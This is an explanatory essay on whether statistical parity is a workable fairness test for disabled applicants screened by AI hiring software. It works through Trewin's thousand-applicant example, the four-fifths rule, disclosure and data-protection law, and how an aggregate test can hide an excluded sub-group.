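# Statistical parity for people with disabilities: what it requires, what it hides and how it relates to merit

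## Disability and a shortlist of twenty

Statistical parity is a test of fairness between groups. An employer meets it for people with disabilities when it selects about the same share of them as of other applicants. Most research on such tests concerns race and gender, and these tests fit disability rather badly. Shari Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, explained why using an imaginary job opening with a thousand applicants and software that suggests whom to interview.

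### How software draws up a shortlist

An employer with a thousand applications and time for twenty interviews will reject most applicants after a very brief review, which software now often does. SHRM (2026), the American association for human resources staff, found that AI was used more in recruiting than in any other area of personnel work, with an adoption rate of 27%, and that common uses included résumé screening and candidate matching. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, audited developers and providers of such tools and found products that score a candidate's skills from a written application or CV.

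The software usually consists of several programs. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring systems as assemblies of parts from different vendors. Suppose an employer collects a test, a résumé and a letter from each applicant. A parser sorts the résumé's text into fields such as job titles, dates and degrees. A matching model compares those fields, and perhaps the wording of the letter, with the job description. The test platform supplies the answers and sometimes the time each one took. A scoring model turns all this into a number for each applicant. The system ranks applicants by that number, and those who meet a cut-off go forward.

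Developers usually build the scoring model with machine learning, running a program over many past cases until it picks up the patterns that go with a good outcome. Trewin describes three ways in which this can go wrong for disabled people. Recruiters may have passed over disabled applicants in the past cases, and the model then repeats their choices. The past cases may include too few disabled people for any pattern to show. Or the developers may use something easy to measure, such as time taken on a test, in place of what they care about, such as skill.

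Sharma and Molamohammadi add that such a fault can be hard to trace to any one component. A résumé parser may show no bias when an auditor checks it alone and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off. Similarly, a test platform that records how long people take does no harm until another component, perhaps from another company, uses the times to rank them.

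### A thousand applicants, fifty of them disabled

In Trewin's example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of whom have disabilities. Every applicant takes an online test of their knowledge of the field. An AI-based system uses the test results, résumés and application letters to suggest 20 people for interview. Under statistical parity, one of the 20 would have a disability.

Five of the applicants use assistive technologies such as a screen reader or a magnifier. They answer slowly because the test is not fully accessible and parts of it work poorly with their equipment. If the system treats long response times as a sign of weak knowledge, it can shut out all five, even without any record that they are disabled. Trewin does not say what disabilities the other 45 have.

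A modest penalty is enough to cause this, because only one applicant in fifty gets an interview. Someone who would come tenth on knowledge alone misses the shortlist if eleven more people move ahead.

The slowness has little to do with what the five know. A screen reader speaks the contents of a screen aloud or sends them to a Braille display, one item at a time. A sighted applicant can see four possible answers at once, while an applicant with a screen reader hears them in turn and may have to go back to compare them. A magnifier shows only a small part of the page at a time. If a button has no text label, a blind applicant may have to guess what it does. Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* that a slow test-taker may be having trouble typing or accessing the test, rather than trouble with the material.

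Timing can mislead a computer about other people too. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, mention people with dyslexia who read slowly and people who find quick, accurate movements difficult. They also note that many systems already judge whether input is genuine by how long a person takes, for instance to tell humans from bots or honest online workers from spammers. So timing could also count against some of Trewin's other 45 applicants, even if they use no special equipment.

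The example is invented, so how much it shows depends partly on whether real hiring resembles it. The inaccessible test does have real counterparts. Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 blind and low-vision job seekers in the summer of 2024 for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*. One relied on LinkedIn alone because Indeed, another large job site, was not accessible enough. Another took obstacles when applying as a warning about what working for that employer would be like. The paper also cites an earlier finding that only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers can complete job applications on their own.

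The part about scoring is harder to check. Several interviewees believed that software filtered applicants out before any recruiter looked, and some stuffed their résumés with keywords from the job advertisement to get past it. But applicants can't see why a system rejected them. The interviews are strong evidence of obstacles in the forms, but much weaker evidence of how any system treated a slow answer.

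### Assistive technology and reasonable accommodation

Assistive technology is equipment or software that maintains or improves what a person can do. The most important example here is the screen reader. People usually bring their own, which they have chosen, learned and set up to their liking. Many blind people run the voice at a speed that other listeners can't follow.

A reasonable accommodation is a change that an employer or test provider makes to a test, job or workplace to remove a disadvantage that comes from disability. For example, an employer might provide a sign language interpreter at a deaf applicant's interview. In Britain the usual term is "reasonable adjustment".

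Under the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, a reasonable accommodation is a change that is necessary and appropriate in the particular case and does not impose a disproportionate or undue burden. People with disabilities are entitled to such changes, since the treaty counts refusing them as discrimination.

The five applicants in Trewin's example already have their assistive technology, but they still need the employer to make a change. The employer could have the test rebuilt to work properly with a screen reader, allow more time, or leave response times out of the scoring. Rebuilding the test may not be enough by itself, because a person may still need longer to get through a well-made page with a screen reader.

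### Why disability is unusually varied

The preamble to the United Nations Convention describes disability as the result of an "interaction" between people who have impairments and the barriers they meet, both in their surroundings and in other people's attitudes. An impairment is a fact about a body or mind, such as poor sight. On this account, a disability results when the surroundings don't accommodate the impairment. This view has wide support, as 192 countries have now ratified the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Marking historic progress on rights for persons with disabilities*. Guo and colleagues use the same idea under its academic name, the social model of disability, and Trewin describes it more simply as a mismatch between what a person needs and what is on offer.

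This makes "people with disabilities" a strange group to do statistics on. As Trewin and colleagues observe, an inaccessible test website is no obstacle to a wheelchair user, while someone who depends on a screen reader, or who controls the computer with a keyboard alone, may be unable to finish the test. If the interview room is up a flight of stairs, their positions reverse. Both count among the 50 in either case, but which of them is at a disadvantage depends on the test or interview the employer has set up.

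Impairments also vary widely. The Convention covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments, and its list is open-ended. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) reviews earlier work on how different people fare in the same recruitment process. An applicant with a visual impairment may need more time on the automated test. Extra time would not help an applicant with a history of illness who has no difficulty with the test but loses points for gaps in the CV. Both might do acceptably in a video interview analysed by software, but a person with a speech impairment would not.

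Impairments also come in degrees, combine with one another and change. Two people with the same diagnosis may have little else in common, and Trewin quotes a saying from the autism community: "When you've met one person with autism, you've met one person with autism." Guo and colleagues note that tremor may ease or worsen with the timing of a person's medication, so a computer may recognise a gesture in the morning but not in the afternoon. A person's result on a hiring test may therefore depend on the time of day they take it.

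Trewin and colleagues note that the usual two-way split oversimplifies race and gender too. It fits disability much worse, but that is a difference of degree. Disability differs more sharply in what fair treatment requires. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, note that norms against race and sex discrimination centre on equal treatment, with the applicant's identity playing no part in the decision. Disability law adds accommodation, which means treating some people differently on purpose. In Trewin's example, the system harms the five people by applying the same test with the same timing to all 1,000.

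Wang and colleagues also gave 29 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, candidate profiles for 177 occupations. The profiles fully specified each person's qualifications and stated their race, gender and disability status. Models that had received further training to prepare them for users chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without disabilities. They chose women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. Human employers have shown a far larger bias against disabled applicants, who received 41% fewer positive replies in earlier experiments where researchers sent out matched applications.

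That 6% is an average over models that did not all favor the same group, and it compares only two groups, disabled and non-disabled candidates. It also concerns a different problem from Trewin's, because the profiles were already complete and no candidate had to get through an inaccessible test to earn one. A system could give the word "disabled" no weight and still reject the five applicants for being slow.

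### Trewin's objections to group fairness

Trewin worked at IBM Accessibility Research, a group that works on making technology usable by people with disabilities. The paper is a short position statement and contains no experiment. Researchers had found gender, racial and age discrimination in machine learning models, but according to Trewin nobody had yet explored disability discrimination in them. A year later, Guo and colleagues wrote that the subject had still received little attention, and Trewin and colleagues called the research sparse.

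Research on disability and algorithmic fairness is still a small field. Lenders and Oloo sorted 1,570 papers on algorithmic fairness from roughly fifteen years and found eight that focused on discrimination against people with disabilities. They worked from titles and abstracts, so they will have missed papers that discuss disability only in the main text, but the share would be small even if the true count were several times higher. Sharma and Molamohammadi, writing about hiring systems in 2026, still list disability bias as underexamined.

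Trewin raises three objections to using statistical parity, or group fairness, to test for fairness to disabled people. An employer can't apply the test without knowing which applicants are disabled, and that information is sensitive and often missing. Testing all disabled applicants together may hide discrimination against a smaller group among them, such as the five who use assistive technology, and these smaller groups will rarely be large enough to test separately. Parity also makes no allowance for genuine differences between groups.

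Trewin is more hopeful about individual fairness, the principle that similar applicants should get similar outcomes, though deciding who counts as similar is difficult. Trewin mentions the objection about genuine differences in only one line, without an example, but it is the one objection that no amount of data would remove.

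## What statistical parity requires

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is a condition on selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer chooses. As a formula, the condition is:

P(selected | disabled) = P(selected | not disabled)

P means probability, and the bar means "given that the applicant is". A disabled applicant must have the same chance of selection as a non-disabled applicant. In Trewin's example, the employer picks 20 of 1,000 applicants, or 2%. Parity requires picking 2% of each group, which is one of the 50 disabled applicants and 19 of the other 950.

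*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), an early paper on fairness in automated decisions, points out that if a system meets parity, knowing that it chose someone doesn't help predict whether that person belongs to the group. Disabled people make up 5% of Trewin's applicants, so at parity they also make up 5% of the shortlist.

### Difference, ratio and the four-fifths rule

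Real selections rarely produce identical rates, so an auditor needs a measure of the gap and a tolerance for it. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) gives the two usual measures. The first is the difference between the two rates, which must stay within a chosen limit. The second is the ratio of the disabled applicants' rate to everyone else's, which equals 1 at parity.

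The choice between the difference and the ratio matters when selection is this rare. If the system shortlists no disabled applicants and 2.1% of the others, the difference is only 2.1 percentage points, and an auditor who tolerated gaps of up to five points would pass it. The ratio is 0, the lowest possible value. But the ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. The same system rejects 100% of disabled applicants and 97.9% of the others, and the ratio of those two figures is 1.02, which looks close to parity.

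The best-known tolerance is the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, this generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure works against that group (EEOC, 2024). The rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups, not disability. It may not last long, since the agenda of the EEOC, which enforces US law against discrimination at work, projected a final rule rescinding parts of the guidelines in November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

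Researchers have turned the rule into a formula for any two groups:

(selection rate of one group) ÷ (selection rate of the other) ≥ 0.8

Versions of the 80% rule differ on whether it applies in both directions. Bian and You divide the marginalised group's rate by the privileged group's, so the marginalised group's rate can be higher by any amount without breaking the rule. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) applies the rule in both directions, so neither group's rate may fall below 80% of the other's. If the threshold rises from 0.8 to 1, the two-way version requires exact parity.

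### Why the ratio is so coarse on a short list

The number of disabled applicants on the shortlist must be a whole number, so with 20 places only a few ratios are possible. With no disabled applicants on the shortlist, the ratio is 0. With one, both selection rates are 2% and the ratio is 1. With two, the rates are 4% and 1.9% and the ratio is about 2.1. Trewin's system can't produce a ratio between 0 and 1, so a rule that tolerates a ratio of 0.8 is no more lenient here than one that requires at least 1.

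If the shortlist from the same applicants is extended to 25 places, including one disabled person gives a ratio of 0.79, just under the threshold. Including two gives a ratio of 1.65, and the non-disabled applicants' rate is then only 61% of the disabled applicants' rate. No shortlist of 25 from these applicants can satisfy the two-way rule, however fair the employer is.

The formula concerns an applicant's chances of selection, but a shortlist is only one result of those chances. If the employer instead drew 20 names at random, every applicant would have the same chance, so the procedure would meet the definition. The shortlist would still include no disabled applicants about 35% of the time and exactly one about 38% of the time. A ratio of 0 or 1 on one shortlist is therefore weak evidence of whether a system meets the definition.

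Under the EEOC guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or from similar uses of the procedure elsewhere. Pooling results helps, but even ten rounds of Trewin's selection would allow a shortfall of only one person. With 500 disabled people among 10,000 applicants and 200 interviews, parity would mean ten disabled interviewees. Nine would give a ratio of 0.90, which passes, and eight would give 0.79, which doesn't.

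### What parity leaves open

Suppose the system shortlists one disabled applicant and 19 others. Parity holds exactly, whether the system picked the strongest of the 50 disabled applicants, the weakest, or one more or less at random. The formula includes no measure of ability, so it doesn't matter whether this person can do the job.

Parity also holds however the test treated the other 49, including any of the five assistive technology users who were rejected because of their response times. Similarly, under the EEOC guidelines for race and sex, the agencies will not usually expect an employer to examine the separate parts of a selection process that shows no adverse impact overall. An employer that applied this approach to disability might never look at the timing of the test.

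Parity also does not cover people who never applied. If a job site is so hard to use with a screen reader that most blind people give up, the few who get through may be selected at the same rate as other applicants. The guidelines are stricter than the formula here, because a small gap can still count as adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged a group from applying.

Dwork and colleagues make the best-known argument against relying on parity. They describe cases in which parity holds but the result is "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view. Two of these cases involve choosing badly among the group's members.

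In one, an organisation wants the most talented students and looks for those who studied economics. Advisers in the majority culture steer the most talented towards finance, while advisers in the minority culture steer the most talented towards engineering and the less talented towards finance. The organisation takes equal shares of both groups, so parity holds, but it gets the less talented students from the minority. It does this without meaning harm, because it ignores which group a student comes from. Disability can produce the same effect. If quick answers were a fair sign of knowledge among the 950, ranking by speed would find strong candidates there, but among the 50 it would tend to find people whose impairments don't slow them down.

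In the other case, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their poor record will justify rejecting the group later. Dwork and colleagues admit that this is senseless, but parity permits it. They add a milder version that closely fits the case of a shortlist, in which firms that know auditors will count their interviews invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. Their source is a private communication from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, so this is an anecdote, but it is plausible because an interview costs a firm little and doesn't commit it to hiring anyone.

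Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) add in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that the same thing can happen with no bad intent and no misleading signal, because the system has little or no data on the smaller group. A model trained on past cases that include hardly any disabled people may rank the 950 well and the 50 badly. If the employer then insists on parity, it gets 19 good candidates and one poorly chosen one.

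Parity is therefore not enough to make a selection fair, but Dwork and colleagues grant it one strength. Other information, such as a long response time, can stand in for a record of disability. If such a stand-in lowers the selection rate of disabled applicants as a whole, the gap will show up over enough applicants, even if nobody knows which information caused it. This is because parity depends only on who gets chosen.

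### Other conditions, applied to the shortlist

Researchers have proposed many other conditions, and most of them use information that parity ignores. To compare them, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants could do the job well, with any accommodation they are due. They include 10 of the 50 disabled applicants and 190 of the other 950, so the share is one in five in both groups. (Whether parity costs an employer good candidates depends on what happens when those shares differ.)

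Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares selection rates among qualified people only:

P(selected | disabled, qualified) = P(selected | not disabled, qualified)

In the standard example, a bank decides on loans, and a perfect system could approve everyone who will repay. But an employer with 20 shortlist places and 200 qualified applicants has to turn away 180 of them. Equal opportunity requires the employer to reject qualified disabled applicants at no higher a rate than other qualified applicants.

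Equal accuracy compares how often the system decides correctly for each group, where a correct decision means inviting a qualified person or rejecting an unqualified one. The table applies parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy to three possible shortlists. Each cell gives the figure for disabled applicants first, then the figure for other applicants.

| Shortlist | Selection rate | Selection rate among the qualified | Correct decisions |
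|---|---|---|---|
| 20 qualified non-disabled people | 0% and 2.1% | 0% and 10.5% | 80% and 82.1% |
| 19 qualified non-disabled people, 1 unqualified disabled person | 2% and 2% | 0% and 10% | 78% and 82% |
| 19 qualified non-disabled people, 1 qualified disabled person | 2% and 2% | 10% and 10% | 82% and 82% |

The middle row shows the bad choice that Dwork and colleagues worried about, which meets parity exactly but fails equal opportunity. More surprisingly, the system in the top row, which rejects every disabled applicant, comes close to equal accuracy, because with so few places rejection is the correct decision for most people. Inviting no disabled applicants scores better on this measure than inviting an unqualified one.

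Hardt and colleagues define a stricter condition, equalized odds, that avoids the problem. It requires disabled and other applicants to have equal selection rates both among the qualified and among the unqualified. The top row fails among the qualified. The middle row fails among both the qualified and the unqualified, where the system invites one of the 40 disabled applicants and none of the 760 others.

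Equal accuracy makes more sense for some parts of a hiring system than for the shortlist. Trewin applies it to software that handles speech, writing or gestures, and mentions anecdotal evidence that speech recognition makes a great many errors with deaf speakers. If an employer uses speech recognition to transcribe video interviews, an auditor can compare the transcripts with the recordings and count the errors for each group.

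Checking who is qualified is much harder. Hardt and colleagues assume that the data include the true outcome, as a bank's records do once a loan falls due, but an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. For everyone else it must use a stand-in, such as a test score or a prediction based on past ratings of employees. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, find that errors in hiring data vary between groups and are most critical in these measures of employability, which carry over the biases of human raters. If the employer treats a good score on the timed test as proof of qualification, the five slow applicants count as unqualified, and the system can reject all of them and still satisfy equal opportunity. Parity avoids this particular mistake because it does not use qualifications.

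Conditional parity is a compromise that requires equal selection rates among people who are alike on some factor relevant to the job. Bian and You credit it to a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, and put the word "legitimate" in quotation marks when they describe such factors. Suppose the job calls for five years' experience, which 10 of the disabled applicants and 380 of the others have, and the system shortlists 20 people only from these 390. If one of the 20 is disabled, the selection rates are 10% for disabled applicants and 5% for the others, so the shortlist that met simple parity now selects disabled applicants at twice the rate of the others. If none is disabled, the rates are 0% and 5.3%. Neither shortlist meets conditional parity exactly, because that would require about half a disabled applicant.

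Most of the dispute is then about which factors are legitimate. Experience seems reasonable, but some disabled applicants may lack it because earlier employers turned them down. If the employer accepts response time as a legitimate factor, the system can reject the five slow applicants and still satisfy the condition, as long as it also rejects non-disabled people who are equally slow.

### Parity as a diagnostic, a constraint or a target

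The EEOC guidelines use selection rates as a diagnostic. A ratio below four-fifths puts the employer under pressure to show that the procedure is valid, for example with data linking test scores to job performance, but it doesn't settle whether the employer discriminated. Parity can be a rough measure and still be useful for this purpose, because people look into the reasons for a gap before acting on it.

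Developers can also build parity into the model as a constraint. The training program then looks for the most accurate model among those whose selection rates for the two groups are close enough. Selection is a yes-or-no decision, so selection rates change in jumps, but training usually proceeds by small adjustments. *Fair Supervised Learning* therefore uses smooth approximations of the unfairness measure. The constraint applies to rates across many cases, so the model may still shortlist no disabled applicants, or three, for any particular job.

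Dwork and colleagues designed a version of the constraint that also guards against careless choices within the group. It matches each disabled applicant with the non-disabled people who most resemble them for the purposes of the job, spreading the matches evenly over the larger group, and gives the disabled applicant the average chance of those people. With 50 disabled applicants and 950 others, each one's matches add up to 19 people. In the simplest case the employer can rank everyone on one scale and take the top of the list. The strongest disabled applicant then matches the 19 strongest others, and all 20 get interviews. (The full method also gives close competitors similar chances, which blurs the cut-off.)

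This would work even if the test took the same number of points off all 50 disabled applicants, because their ranking relative to each other would stay the same. In Trewin's example, the test penalizes only five of them. These five drop behind the other 45, and the matching cannot correct their ranking.

A target is a figure set in advance for an employer to reach. Until August 2026, the US government had a goal that people with disabilities make up 7% of its contractors' workers. Williams Mullen's *OFCCP Issues Final Rule Removing Disability Tracking and Utilization Goals* describes the government abandoning it. Legal quotas in other countries work on a similar principle. The 7% was a share of the workforce, so it didn't depend on who applied, whereas parity compares selection rates among applicants. If no disabled people apply, the employer has no selection rate for them to compare, but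 it is still as far from a workforce target as before.

Parity can become a target if an employer knows that auditors will check its rates and selects people with the check in mind. In Zarsky's anecdote, auditors used the rates as a diagnostic, but the firms had already arranged their interviews to make the rates look right.

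## Knowing which applicants are disabled

To compare selection rates, an auditor needs to know how many disabled people applied and how many of them were selected. Trewin's example includes both numbers, but real employers often have neither, because the law limits what they may ask and many applicants prefer not to disclose a disability.

Some employers take a lack of demographic data as evidence that their hiring is unbiased. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of 16 people involved in New York City's hiring audits, quotes an auditor whose clients did not collect data on ethnicity or gender because it was sensitive, and then claimed that bias was impossible. But Trewin's system excluded the five slow applicants without any record of who was disabled.

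### What an employer may ask

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making a job offer, though they may ask whether someone can do particular tasks. After an offer they may ask about disability if they ask everyone starting the same kind of job, but that is too late for a parity test. Trewin's employer could find out which of the people it hired were disabled, but not which of the hundreds it had already rejected. Federal contractors were an exception until 2026, because the government required them to invite applicants to say voluntarily whether they were disabled.

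The ban is meant to stop employers from deliberately holding a disability against applicants, which they can't do if they don't know about it. But it also makes accidental discrimination harder to find.

European data protection law treats health data, which would include a record that someone is blind, as a "special category" of personal data, which organisations may process only if a specific exception applies. Trewin adds that people in Europe can ask an organisation to delete data about them, so an employer that once had this information may no longer have it.

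Allowing employers to ask about disability would not solve the problem, because applicants can decline to answer. Trewin and a team of American labour researchers, whose experiment is described below, believe that applicants often do not disclose disabilities, but neither gives a rate.

### What disclosure can cost

Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2015), in *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, tested how employers respond to applicants who do disclose a disability. In the summer of 2013 they answered 6,016 advertisements for accounting jobs in the United States with invented applications, one per employer. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, and a third mentioned no disability. They chose these conditions because neither should limit an accountant's work. Every letter mentioned volunteering for a disability organisation, so an interest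 in the subject could not explain a difference in replies.

Employers showed interest in 4.87% of the applicants who disclosed a disability and 6.58% of those who did not, a drop of 26%. The drop was almost the same for both conditions. "Interest" includes requests for more documents and suggestions to apply for another post. For interview invitations alone, the drop was 11%, which could easily be due to chance.

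The gap was wider for better-qualified applicants. Half of the résumés described a certified accountant with six years' experience, and the drop for these was 34%. For people just out of college, the gap was a third as large in percentage points. Much of the overall gap came from private firms with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA does not cover.

The experiment may understate how much disclosure hurts an applicant's chances, since some recruiters probably never read the cover letter. It could also overstate the effect a little, because each disclosing letter assured the employer that the disability would not interfere with the work, and some recruiters may have reacted to that rather awkward sentence. Ameri and colleagues cite a similar experiment in Belgium, covering blindness, deafness and autism, in which employers responded 47% less often to disabled applicants.

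These applicants told the recruiter directly, whereas an employer collecting data for a parity test would normally use a separate form and keep it from whoever makes the decision. If the decision-maker never sees the form, disclosing a disability on it should not harm the applicant. But applicants can't check this, so staying silent is a sensible precaution.

### How partial disclosure distorts the ratio

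With a single shortlist, partial disclosure can make parity look like a large disparity. Suppose Trewin's system chooses one disabled applicant and 19 others, which is exact parity, and that 25 of the 50 disabled applicants have disclosed their disability. The measured ratio of selection rates is about 2.1 if the chosen disabled applicant is among the 25, and 0 if not.

Pooling many vacancies gives larger numbers but does not remove the problem. Twenty vacancies like Trewin's have 20,000 applicants, 1,000 of them disabled, and 400 interview places. If the system selects 10 disabled applicants, their selection rate is 1%, against 2.05% for everyone else (390 of 19,000), so the true ratio is about 0.49, far below four-fifths.

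Now suppose that half of the disabled applicants disclose, and that the employer counts everyone else as not disabled. The auditor compares 500 known disabled applicants with the other 19,500 people. The result depends on how many of the 10 successful disabled applicants happen to be among the 500:

| Disclosed, among the 10 selected | Rate for those who disclosed | Rate for everyone else | Measured ratio |
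|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.05% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 2.04% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.03% | 0.49 |
| 9 | 1.8% | 2.01% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.00% | 1.00 |

The same 20 shortlists can therefore look like total exclusion or perfect parity. The rate for everyone else barely moves, because 500 extra people make little difference to a group of 19,000. Nearly all of the error is in the other rate:

measured rate = true rate × (share of selected disabled applicants who disclosed) ÷ (share of all disabled applicants who disclosed)

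If the two shares are equal, as in the middle row, the measured ratio is almost exactly right even though half the data is missing. The bias comes from a link between disclosing and being selected, not from a low disclosure rate by itself, and the employer cannot see that link in its own records.

Some of the gap between the shares will be due to chance. If each of the 10 were equally likely to have disclosed or not, three or fewer would have disclosed about 17% of the time, so a reading of 0.29 or lower would not be surprising. Nine or more would have disclosed only about 1% of the time, so a reading of 0.90 would usually have some other cause.

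An employer's records can overstate the selection rate of disabled applicants if successful applicants are more likely to disclose. The employer might learn about some disabilities only when people ask for an interpreter or a step-free room for their interview, so it would hear mostly from applicants who got that far. People whose impairments hardly affect the test might also disclose more readily than the people it shuts out. The records can also understate the rate. If recruiters see the disclosures and respond less favourably, as employers did in the accounting experiment, the disabled applicants who are selected will mostly be those who didn't disclose.

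### Why New York's hiring audits leave out disability

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known attempt to make employers run tests of this kind. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares groups using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. The employer must publish the results but does not have to act on them.

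The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An earlier draft of the law required auditors to check tools against all applicable employment discrimination law, including the law on disability. In February 2021, 20 civil society groups asked the City Council to build on this requirement in a letter that appears as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021). The council had cut the audits back by the time it passed the bill in November. Fortune (2021) reported criticism of the omission of disability from Alexandra Givens, the president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

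The council does not appear to have given a reason for the omission. In an article by SHRM on the new law, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the narrower version removed any incentive to look for discrimination against disabled, older or LGBTQ+ workers. Frida Polli, then chief executive of Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring assessments, gave the clearest explanation in response. She said that such firms don't get information about age and disability from candidates, and that asking a candidate about a disability is illegal.

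Polli's point about the law is broadly right, but it doesn't show that auditing for disability was impossible. Contractors were already inviting applicants to identify themselves as disabled, and Polli's company got around this by comparing people who chose accommodations with people who did not. This comparison would leave out disabled people who never asked for an accommodation. It might still have caught the problem in Trewin's example if the five assistive technology users had asked for more time.

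The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) suggests a more mundane reason: the audit categories are the ones employers already have to report to the EEOC, which do not include disability. Even this data was often missing. The interviews in *Auditing Work* describe auditors guessing people's race and gender from their names, which the rules forbid, and a client that assumed half its applicants were women. A name reveals little about disability, and software that guessed it from other clues would expose something people may have chosen to keep private.

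Adding disability to the list would not have guaranteed a result either, because auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Disabled people are 5% of Trewin's applicants, but if fewer than two in five disclosed their disability, the known group would be below 2%. Smaller groups, such as the five, would be below 2% even if everyone disclosed.

The 20 groups themselves had doubts about relying on statistics. They wrote that an audit could not capture the range of disabilities, or the different ways people experience the same one, as well as it could capture race or gender. They did not suggest dropping disability from the audit, but they also wanted vendors to explain how they had designed their tools to avoid the bias that audits would miss.

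### What the EU now allows

The European Union still treats health data as sensitive but makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. The AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, at first gave this exception only to "providers", the companies that develop AI systems, and only for high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to "deployers", the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An employer can now rely on the exception when checking a hiring tool it has bought.

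Under *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, the processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose. The organisation must secure the data, limit who can see it and record why it was needed. It may not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Before the EU adopted the changes, its data protection bodies had urged it to keep the exception narrow, the National Law Review reported.

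Two of these conditions make a parity test harder to run. Disabled applicants are so few that an auditor needs to pool many vacancies, and so has to keep the data for a long time. New York lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool, but the EU's ban on access by other parties, read literally, would stop an employer from sending disability records to the vendor for this purpose.

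Employers also do not have to use the exception. Providers of high-risk systems do have to look for bias, though the same amendments delayed the high-risk rules. Article 4a does not require applicants to disclose a disability either, so an employer fully covered by the exception could still end up with the distorted ratios in the table.

### Whether to collect the data

White accepts in *Fairness of AI for People with Disabilities* that developers need data from disabled people to make their systems fair, and often to make them usable at all. But White also accepts that the same data can directly or indirectly reveal someone's disability to people who might misuse it. White, who worked at Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, adds that some people's disabilities make it hard for them to give informed consent.

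Trewin gives an example of this risk, a lawsuit against ACT, which runs a widely used American college admission test. Students with disabilities accused it of illegally revealing their disabilities to the colleges they were applying to. It had also been selling such information to third parties. Students would typically have had to tell a testing organisation about a disability to get accommodations, so those who most needed help had little choice about disclosing.

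White hopes that privacy-preserving techniques will help. One of them, differential privacy, adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. It works best with large groups. In the table above, each additional selected applicant who had disclosed a disability moves the ratio by about 0.1, so noise equivalent to one or two people could turn a failing result into a passing one.

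Refusing to collect the data also harms disabled people. Without it, an employer has little reason to suspect that its test is unfair to them, and a rejected applicant has little evidence for a challenge. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, discuss a related conflict in British law. Data protection law restricts the use of disability status in an automated decision about someone, while equality law may in practice require its use, for instance because the person is entitled to an adjustment.

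The case for collecting the data seems strongest where applicants volunteer it, the people making the decision never see it, and there are enough applicants to show a pattern. An employer filling a single job will rarely have enough. Some faults are easier to find without applicant data. The employer in Trewin's example could pay several screen reader users to take the online test before it opened, time them, and see that the scoring would rank them too low. This would miss faults that affected people the employer had not thought to invite.

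## How a passing result can hide an excluded sub-group

Suppose every disabled applicant discloses and the employer's records are complete. The employer in Trewin's example can then compare the two selection rates directly. They may be equal even though the online test has shut out everyone who uses assistive technology. This is sub-group concealment, in which an aggregate test, which treats all people with disabilities as one group, gives a passing result while a smaller group among them fares badly. Trewin covers it in a single sentence, but working through the arithmetic shows how many people an employer could exclude without failing the aggregate test.

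### An average of unequal rates

The selection rate of disabled applicants is an average of the rates of the sub-groups within them, weighted by size. With two sub-groups, the formula is:

rate for all disabled applicants = w × (rate for technology users) + (1 − w) × (rate for other disabled applicants)

Here w is the share of disabled applicants who use assistive technology. In the example it is 5 out of 50, or 10%.

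If the system shortlists one disabled applicant, say a wheelchair user, the selection rate is zero for the five technology users and 2.2% for the other 45 disabled applicants. The rate for all 50 is 2%, which is exact parity.

A single shortlist is a weak illustration, though. Each of the five would have only a 2% chance under a fair system, so all five would miss the shortlist about 90% of the time anyway. The unfairness is that the timing left them with no chance at all, which matters more as they keep applying. Over 20 such vacancies, the results might look like this:

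| Group | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive technology users | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Other disabled applicants | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| All disabled applicants | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Applicants without disabilities | 19,000 | 380 | 2% |
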